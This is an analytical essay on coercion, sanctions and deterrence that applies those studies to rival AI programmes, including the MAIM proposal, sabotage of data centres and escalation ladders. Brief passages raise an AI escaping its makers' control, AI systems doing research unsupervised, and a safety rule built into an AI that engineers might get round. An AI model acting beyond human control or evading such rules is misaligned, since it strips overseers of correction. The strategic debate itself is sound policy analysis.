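When a government gives up an idea because it expects punishment, there is no ultimatum or sanction for researchers to count, and there may not even be a memo. Nicholas Miller's 2014 article, "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions", attempts to measure this kind of success.

In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that required cuts in aid to countries acquiring certain nuclear technology. Miller argues that these laws made the threat of sanctions believable for the first time. Governments that depended on the United States would then never start a weapons programme. Only governments with little to lose would go ahead, so sanctions imposed on them would usually fail.

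Miller tested this on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, and separately compiled cases in which Washington had threatened or imposed nonproliferation sanctions. After the laws passed, states that depended heavily on the United States became much less likely to start a programme. Sanctions against programmes already under way had a poor record. Daniel Drezner had found something similar in a broader 2003 study of American economic pressure, in which threats often won larger concessions than imposed sanctions did.

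The histories of America's clients mostly fit this account. Israel, South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan all started their programmes before the laws existed or had much force. Taiwan fits less well, because it depended heavily on Washington and still resumed secret work in the 1980s. Other factors may also explain the fall in new programmes. Most countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by then, and dependent states often had American protection and so less need for a bomb. Miller's comparison over time helps address the point about protection, since many of these states had also depended on Washington before the laws, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the laws from everything else that changed in the late 1970s.

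The bias that Miller describes is a selection effect, and it can be very large. Suppose 100 governments hear of a new sanctions law. Seventy depend on the country that passed it, and none of them starts a programme. The other 30 start anyway, and sanctions later stop three of them. A dataset of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of 10 percent. If the law deterred all 70, the true rate would be 73 percent.

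However, inactivity does not prove deterrence either. If 60 of the 70 dependent governments never wanted a bomb, the law changed 13 decisions out of 40, or about a third. The records look the same whether a government was deterred or never wanted a bomb. The number of unrecorded successes therefore depends on how many governments would have built a bomb without the threat, and estimates of that are always uncertain.

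Selection effects can also keep an owner's most frightening threats out of lists of crises, as they can with the archives. Fuhrmann and Kreps's study is less vulnerable to this than a study of crises alone, because it compares pairs of states in which one considered an attack with pairs in which neither did. But it could attribute peace to the threat of retaliation only with a good measure of what each owner could destroy.

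### No dataset of threats against unrelated assets

None of these datasets was built to isolate threats against unrelated assets. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on the programmes themselves. Sechser's dataset covers many kinds of demands, most unrelated to a weapons programme, and threats ranging from border raids to invasions. Miller's study comes closest, because losing American aid hurts a country without directly slowing its scientists. But American sanctions often also cut off reactor fuel or equipment that a programme needs.

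A suitable dataset would need to record what the threatening state put at risk, how much the other side valued it, and what happened to the programme afterwards. It would also need to separate threats by owners from threats by challengers. Researchers could fairly easily record what was put at risk in disputes since 1945, but they would find it much harder to establish how much a government privately valued a city or a trade. Joshua Epstein's complaint about guessing what the Kremlin valued would apply to almost every entry.

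The famous cases are a poor substitute, because historians know most about the disputes that came close to war.

### The same damage by different means

An experiment can keep the damage the same and change only how it happens. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider did this in a survey study published in 2019. Schneider had presented the design earlier in slides that the research company NSI (2018) put online. Members of the American public read about one of nine attacks on a US power station, each combining a type of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with a result (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout). Schneider compared how much each group supported retaliatory air strikes.

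In one study, people were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after an attack by other means, even when they thought the damage was comparable. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) list the study as evidence in a debate over whether thresholds depend on the effects of an attack or on the means. The result supports the view that means matter, and the Cold War view that the type of weapon can matter more than the number of dead.

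If the result holds outside a survey, a challenger could shut down a port by hacking it with less risk of a military reply than by firing a missile at its cranes. Iran's suspected cyberattacks of 2011 to 2013 fit this, since Washington responded to those on American banks with an indictment. But a lower risk of retaliation does not necessarily give the challenger more coercive power, and nobody lifted sanctions because of those attacks. Schneider judged in the slides that cyber operations were not the best way to deter an opponent in other domains.

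This tolerance may have a limit. In a study published in 2022, Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel simulated news reports of terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when they killed people. The public might therefore react very differently to an attack on a port's booking system than to one on a hospital's, and a hacker cannot always tell in advance whether an attack will cause deaths.

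The presence of people also affects how governments respond to attacks on military equipment. Erik Lin-Greenberg ran several versions of a war game in which players responded less forcefully when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down an aircraft with a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and President Trump called off air strikes at the last minute, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. By this logic, an attack on a nearly empty data centre may provoke a weaker response than an attack on an office full of engineers, though a hospital may depend on the data centre.

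Joshua Kertzer compared experiments that had used both political elites and ordinary citizens, and reported in 2022 that changing the scenario usually affected the two groups in similar ways. This suggests that although survey respondents have less information and less at stake than the presidents who decide on retaliation, the difference may matter less than it seems. A bigger problem is probably that surveys present as certain what a president would have to find out. For example, respondents are told that a cyberattack destroyed a power station, but a president may spend the first week trying to learn whether it was an attack.

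None of these experiments used a scenario about a dispute over a technology programme. They show how people may react when a state damages an asset such as a power station, but not whether the threat of damage would persuade a programme's owner to stop it.

### Games about cyberattacks and AI

War games add an opponent and group pressure. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a crisis game with 580 players. The researchers varied whether a team had a secret way to disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system had a similar weakness.

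Teams that knew their own system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. Teams with a secret cyber weapon were the greater danger, because they were overconfident in it and so more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Some vulnerable teams also gave junior commanders authority to launch or relied on automation, which raises the risk of an accident.

Fear plays a smaller role in these games than in preventive war theory. The two are compatible because the theory concerns a rival that will be stronger in a few years, while the players faced an immediate crisis. Confidence also seems to have mattered in February 2026, when Trump underestimated the risk to Hormuz.

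Intelligence Rising is a game about AI rivalry. Teams play governments and technology companies over several simulated years, choosing what to research and whether to cooperate. In 2024 its organisers drew lessons from 43 games held over four years. Players often reached international agreements but found it hard to keep them robust. Cybersecurity was important throughout, and unexpected crises could change the course of AI development. The organisers also concluded that AI could be destabilising well before it became radically transformative, which supports the view that trouble starts before a programme is finished.

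These lessons came from asking the people who ran the games what they saw. That is a reasonable way to find recurring storylines, but it cannot show how often teams extended a dispute over AI to trade, territory or an ally, or whether doing so worked. The games are also several years old, and their players were imagining AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

RAND has also been running exercises on AGI with human players, to explore how the United States should prepare and respond. An exercise meant to help officials prepare may put every team through the same surprising event. To find out whether that event causes escalation, a researcher needs to compare those games with others that leave it out.

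League and Dawson wrote in *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) that most of the supposedly analytical games they had reviewed used too few control runs and did not properly quantify statistical significance. They say the players' backgrounds are one source of bias that is hard to control. Even without bias, a striking result can be nearly meaningless if it comes from only a few teams. If three teams out of four threaten a port, the true rate among similar teams could be anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent. With 30 teams out of 40, the range narrows to about 59 to 87 percent. Counting players instead of teams can overstate the sample size, because five people on one team make one decision.

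Games can still reveal how a group reaches a decision. War on the Rocks describes the discussion after a game as essential because it lets players explain their reasoning. Those explanations would be valuable for studying disputes over technology programmes. If a team blockades an island instead of attacking an AI laboratory, the organisers can ask whether the team could not find the laboratory, feared a reprisal, or had wanted the island all along.

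A game could also test the theory that challengers turn to other targets when they cannot reach the programme. Half the teams would know where the rival's AI chips were, and the other half would know only that they existed. Suppose that 30 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second threatened an unrelated asset. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, the organisers would need about 42 teams in each group, or 420 people at five to a team.

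## Forecasts and proposals about rival AI programmes

No state is publicly known to have attacked another's AI project to slow it down. People who write about such attacks argue from theory, from the nuclear cases and from guesses about what AI will soon be able to do. Much of the debate is about one proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Its name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack on the other would have been destroyed in return.

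### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that if a state is about to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. (Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.) Rivals have reason to fear the project whether or not the state keeps control of its AI. With control, the state could dominate every other country, and without it, the AI could threaten everyone, including the people who made it.

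"Superintelligence Strategy" warns especially of an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and build their own successors. It imagines an AI researcher that works about 100 times as fast as a human, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made progress only ten times faster, they would fit a decade of research into a year. The resulting shift in power would be both large and fast, which Powell found a shift must be to cause a war.

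Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, they argue, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. They also want governments to maintain this vulnerability deliberately. Their example of an escalation ladder has five levels:

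1. Espionage against AI developers.
2. Covert sabotage of an AI project.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same sites.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres at once or threats to assets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which describes a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), says that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Pressure on assets outside the rival's AI programme comes only at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, after every measure aimed at the programme itself, whereas it starts at rung 4 of Herman Kahn's 44-rung ladder.

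Rivals would discuss the escalation ladder in advance, so that neither mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and agree not to fortify them. Inspections would help a challenger avoid attacking ordinary AI services. AI systems might carry out the inspections, examining a project's code and reporting only whether it broke the rules.

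### A last resort and an early deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues place threats against unrelated assets at the top of their ladder, but also suggest using them near the beginning of a dispute. They write that states could deter a project to build data centres deep underground by threatening non-AI assets "long before it goes online".

This is consistent if making a threat and carrying it out are separate steps. A challenger could threaten this year to blockade a port if the owner finishes an underground data centre, then not blockade anything for five years. But the published ladder puts the threat itself among the broader hostilities at the top. An owner that took the ladder literally might read an early threat as a sign that war was close, which is the sort of misunderstanding the ladder is meant to prevent.

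An early threat does have advantages. The owner has spent little on the project by then and can drop it without dismantling anything in public. Satellite images can show a large excavation but not what a computer is calculating. A challenger that waits until the AI is in training has to compel an owner that may expect to succeed within months.

But an early threat is harder to believe. Five years before an AI system could be dangerous, the challenger still has time for diplomacy, espionage and other milder measures, and the owner knows it. Shortly before that point, those measures have failed and the challenger is more desperate, so the threat is more believable, but the owner has less reason to give way.

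The two uses of the threat suit different kinds of project. If an owner's data centres are exposed, a challenger can try sabotage first and keep threats against other assets as a last resort. If the owner has fortified them, sabotage may not work, and such threats are among the few options left. Fortifying a data centre could therefore shift the danger to ports and cities. That gives an owner some reason to accept MAIM's proposed ban on fortification, although accepting it would leave the owner's most valuable programme open to attack.

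### Why the threat of sabotage may not be enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. They argue that an owner loses its programme whether it stops under threat or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

The objection is strong, but it also suggests that a threat against an unrelated asset could deter an owner when the prospect of sabotage alone would not. Suppose success would be worth 100 to the owner, finishing the project would cost 10 more, and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping it. The expected value of carrying on is then 20 − 10 = 10, and stopping is worth zero, so the owner carries on. If the challenger also threatens a port worth 100, and carrying on raises the chance of losing it by 15 percentage points, the expected value of carrying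 on falls by 15 to −5, so the owner stops.

Without the danger of sabotage, carrying on would be worth 90, and the challenger would have to raise the chance of losing the port by more than 90 percentage points. The two threats therefore work much better together, because the owner might give up a programme with little chance of success to save the port, even if it would never give up one that was likely to succeed.

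The calculation changes if the challenger has an AI programme of its own. Suppose the owner would lose 30 if its rival got superintelligence first. Stopping would then leave the owner at −30. Carrying on would give it a 20 percent chance of winning 100 and an 80 percent chance of losing 30, which comes to −14 after the cost of 10. The threat to the port lowers that to −29, still slightly better than stopping. The threat that worked before now fails because the challenger has not promised to stop its own programme. In an AI race, the owner therefore needs an assurance about the challenger's AI programme as well as one about the port.

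Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM is useful even against an owner determined to continue. That owner would have to spend money and effort protecting its computers, leaving less for research. Rivals could also tie their threats to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, and push the owner towards safer ones. If the owner refused to talk and kept fortifying, rivals would at least know that it was belligerent.

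The point about cost is convincing because it does not depend on the owner's consent. The inference about belligerence is weaker, because an owner might fortify its data centres purely for defence, and MAIM gives it reason to fear an attack.

### Assets that are hard to separate from AI

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say which non-AI assets they have in mind. The obvious candidates have varying connections with AI:

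| Asset | Connection with AI | What a threat to it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Its factories make most of the world's most advanced AI chips | Stopping shipments would slow any programme that uses the chips, whether or not its owner gave way |
| Power grids | They supply data centres, homes and hospitals | The target could be an input or an unrelated asset, depending on who loses power |
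| Satellites | Rivals use them to find and watch data centres | Their loss would not slow AI training but would make an agreement harder to check |
| Data centres in third countries | They may hold either side's AI work alongside a bank's records | The host country would be drawn into the dispute |
| Trade in cars, food or tourism | Very little | The threat could affect the programme only if the owner gave way |

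Taiwan is the most important of these assets and the least separate from the AI dispute. An analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that Beijing might see an offensive against the island as a way both to achieve unification and to remove America's advantage in AI. Its main motive would still be political. The threat would be easier to believe because China could slow American AI this way without Washington's consent. But China has claimed Taiwan for decades, so a promise to leave the island alone in return for an AI concession would be very hard to believe.

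By contrast, a promise to resume trade in ordinary goods is easy to believe, but stopping that trade does not slow the programme if its owner refuses to give way.

Data centres abroad complicate the categories further. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia may be running part of a Chinese AI programme there. Bombing the data centre would attack the programme, Malaysian territory and the property of whoever owns the chips. The programme's owner might regard the attack as limited, while the Malaysian government regarded it as an invasion.

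### Unclear red lines

Preparations to extract plutonium gave the United States a fairly clear step to object to in 1994. An AI developer can advance more gradually, adding a few thousand chips every month and letting AI systems do slightly more of the research each time. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States could advance in such small steps that China would never have an obvious moment to intervene. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond.

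Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

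That example is weaker than it looks, because the grid might have escaped attack for other reasons. Most states that could attack it have had no cause to start a war with the United States. A blackout is also easy to notice, whereas a recursion would happen inside a company's computers. Vagueness is probably less of a problem when both sides can see that something has happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that if the two governments have failed to agree on a line, small attacks can show the AI project's owner that it has crossed one. This could work if the attack is on the project, since the target indicates the complaint, but it would work badly with an unrelated asset such as a port.

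Knowing who carried out an attack also matters more when the target is an unrelated asset. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that MAIM could not rely on attribution as nuclear deterrence does. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that it does not need to, because anonymous sabotage can still stop a project. A threat against a port, however, works only if the rival knows who is making it.

Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early, before a project was dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this could happen but blame the race to superintelligence, which would create the same temptation without MAIM. They may be right about the temptation, but a government that has prepared and rehearsed sabotage can act on a mistaken report faster than one that has not, as the German army's ready-made plans helped to show in 1914. The inspections MAIM recommends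 would reduce this risk, but they need more cooperation than any other part of the proposal.

### An estimate of about one in four

Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is to be true. China is the challenger in this version and the United States is the owner, although Delaney says the same reasoning applies if they swap roles.

| Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|
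| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent, which Delaney calls the chance that such a confrontation will slow AI by at least six months. But the second claim already includes that delay, so by these numbers the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down. The remaining 17 percent is the chance that China seriously damages American AI and the United States does not back down. Delaney gives no separate figure for that outcome, though it is the most likely of the three outcomes to lead to a large war.

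The estimates are personal judgements. Lowering each by ten points reduces the result to 15 percent, and raising each by ten points increases it to 39 percent. The estimates also affect one another. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so anyone who lowers the third estimate should probably lower the second too.

Delaney thinks China's main reason to attack would be the commitment problem, since it could not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty once American power was overwhelming. China might hold back, however, if it feared escalation or expected to catch up by stealing the American model. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's type of AI will lead to superintelligence. Delaney expects American voters to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning an AI race, but warns that hawks might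 portray any compromise as weakness.

The calculation leaves out deterrence that works without an attack. If Washington slowed its AI programme because it feared sabotage, the second claim would be false even though China's threat had succeeded. The calculation also leaves out pressure on unrelated assets. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions ranges from cyberattacks on data centres to nuclear explosions, and only a footnote adds sanctions, export controls and proxy wars. The 25 percent figure therefore does not estimate how often states will threaten a port or an ally over AI.

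### How long a destroyed data centre would matter

Whether an attack could cause a six-month delay depends partly on how fast the owner can replace its chips. Suppose its stock doubles every nine months and an attack destroys half of it. If new chips keep arriving on the original schedule, the stock returns to its previous level in about five months. To keep the stock below that level for six months, the attacker would have to destroy nearly 60 percent of it.

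The delay is shorter if the owner needs many more chips than it has now, because most of those chips have not been made yet. Without an attack, it would have four times its present stock after 18 months. If it lost half its chips today, it would reach that level after about 19 and a half months, and if it lost 90 percent, it would take less than 21.

| Chips destroyed | Time to regain the old stock | Delay in reaching four times the old stock |
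|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 months | 1.5 months |
| 90% | 8.3 months | 2.6 months |

This example is simplified. The owner would also have to rebuild halls, cooling systems and power connections, which could take longer than buying chips. Losing a half-finished training run might also delay the owner by months. But researchers could use the remaining chips more efficiently, and the owner could rent others abroad.

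If the example is roughly right, a single raid on data centres causes little delay while the supply of chips is growing quickly. Interrupting that supply for a year would delay everything by about a year. A challenger that wanted a long delay would therefore have reason to keep attacking, target chip factories or threaten something else, each of which would widen the dispute.

### American strikes and Chinese replies

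Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. The report treats the United States as the likely challenger. It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and considers four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, or both have it.

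Stokes wants American officials to rehearse when and how they might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. If China develops AGI first, Stokes wants Washington to be ready to reverse-engineer or steal the technology. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures, according to i-Media's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026). The options ranged from diplomacy to military strikes on Chinese data centres. Stokes acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, called it reckless to risk a war between nuclear powers over how China might one day use a building.

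Much of the report weakens the case for such a strike. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, which it might sometimes fail to do. The report also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI research as it guides Silicon Valley. There is less reason for a preventive attack if the shift in power is uncertain and the programme's owner is not racing to build AGI.

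Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, replied with an owner's threat against unrelated assets. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), he argues that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and attack American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as targets in the United States. Hu wants China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and says such tough preparations are meant to prevent a war.

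The threat has a clear condition and a simple assurance, since China would strike only if the United States struck first. Striking American data centres in Asia would also be an understandable reprisal, as striking Trombay would have been for an attack on Kahuta. But the data centres are in other countries, which would suffer for an American decision.

Hu's plan for the American mainland is more dangerous. He suggests an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead, which he says China could easily afford. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether such a missile was nuclear while it was in flight. American leaders might fear that it was and respond before it landed.

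Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, and Hu says officials on both sides avoid discussing such a showdown in public. In 1969 Chinese leaders ignored Soviet broadcasts and became alarmed only when Moscow quietly asked other governments about an attack. By that standard, a think-tank report and an online essay are weak signals. However, Hu points out that Stokes has worked in the White House and might return to government, so Chinese planners may not dismiss the idea.

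Official Chinese statements in the same weeks were much milder and responded to other events. On 19 August, a week before the report appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, responded to news that Washington planned to tell its AI partners not to join rival initiatives. Lin said China firmly opposed making countries take sides over AI, according to Dong and Sun's *外交部：坚决反对在人工智能问题上搞选边站队* (2026). On 14 September another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to American AI companies that had called Chinese AI a threat. Guo said AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and countries should develop it openly, according to China.com's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026).

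Trump and Xi discussed limits on AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further discussions. i-Media reported that by early September officials were preparing for a first formal meeting on AI safety later that month. CNAS also recommends such talks and wants them to cover AGI. A channel like this could help either side explain what it would regard as an attack, but each would still need a way to check the other's claims.

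### Restraint and resilience

Other proposals are meant to reduce the fear that would lead a challenger to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* offers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Patell and Guest's work on demonstrating restraint addresses the hardest part of this approach, which is how a country with a large lead in AI could convince others that it would not abuse that lead.

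In Delaney's example, the United States could write into the rules for its most advanced AI that the system must never help to overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. This would tie American leaders' hands whoever was president, but China would have to inspect the AI closely to trust the commitment, and American leaders might not want to give up so much freedom. If engineers found a way round the rule, the promise would lose its force just when China most needed it.

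Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more weight on surviving a rival's success. They propose making the US AI industry more resilient and developing defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than winning the race or slowing it down. A state that expects to remain secure after its rival gets AGI has less reason to start a war beforehand. In the example from Bas and Coe's model, the challenger attacked a programme with a 10 percent annual chance of success if success would shift 30 percent of the stakes. If better defences cut the shift to 15 percent, the challenger would tolerate the programme.

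Resilience conflicts directly with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable so that no state dares to seek dominance, and they warn that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival. Frelinger and Mueller want the AI industry to be able to withstand an attack so that nobody is tempted to try one. Which approach is safer depends on what a challenger does if it cannot attack the programme effectively. It may give up and improve its own defences, or it may threaten the owner's trade, allies or cities. Defences against AI-enabled weapons would make the first response more likely, but fortifying data centres would do little to calm a rival that still feared the AI inside.

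### What states have done so far

States have already used some of the measures these writers discuss, though for other purposes. American chip controls slow Chinese AI by restricting its inputs, and China has responded with controls on minerals. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026. *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now* (Balents, 2026) calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. The attack showed that a state at war will target such buildings and that ordinary drones can reach them. But Iran was retaliating for a war over its nuclear programme, so the attack is little evidence that states will bomb data centres to stop AI.

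In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared the sabotage of AI projects under MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. At the time, the comparison suggested that a challenger could bomb a programme and keep the fighting short, since the June war had lasted twelve days and Iran had retaliated only lightly against the United States. Five months after their essay appeared, the United States and Israel attacked again, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. A rival in an AI dispute might behave differently, especially if both sides had nuclear weapons and more to lose. Still, the precedent now includes a long war over shipping, which the first round of strikes did not foreshadow.
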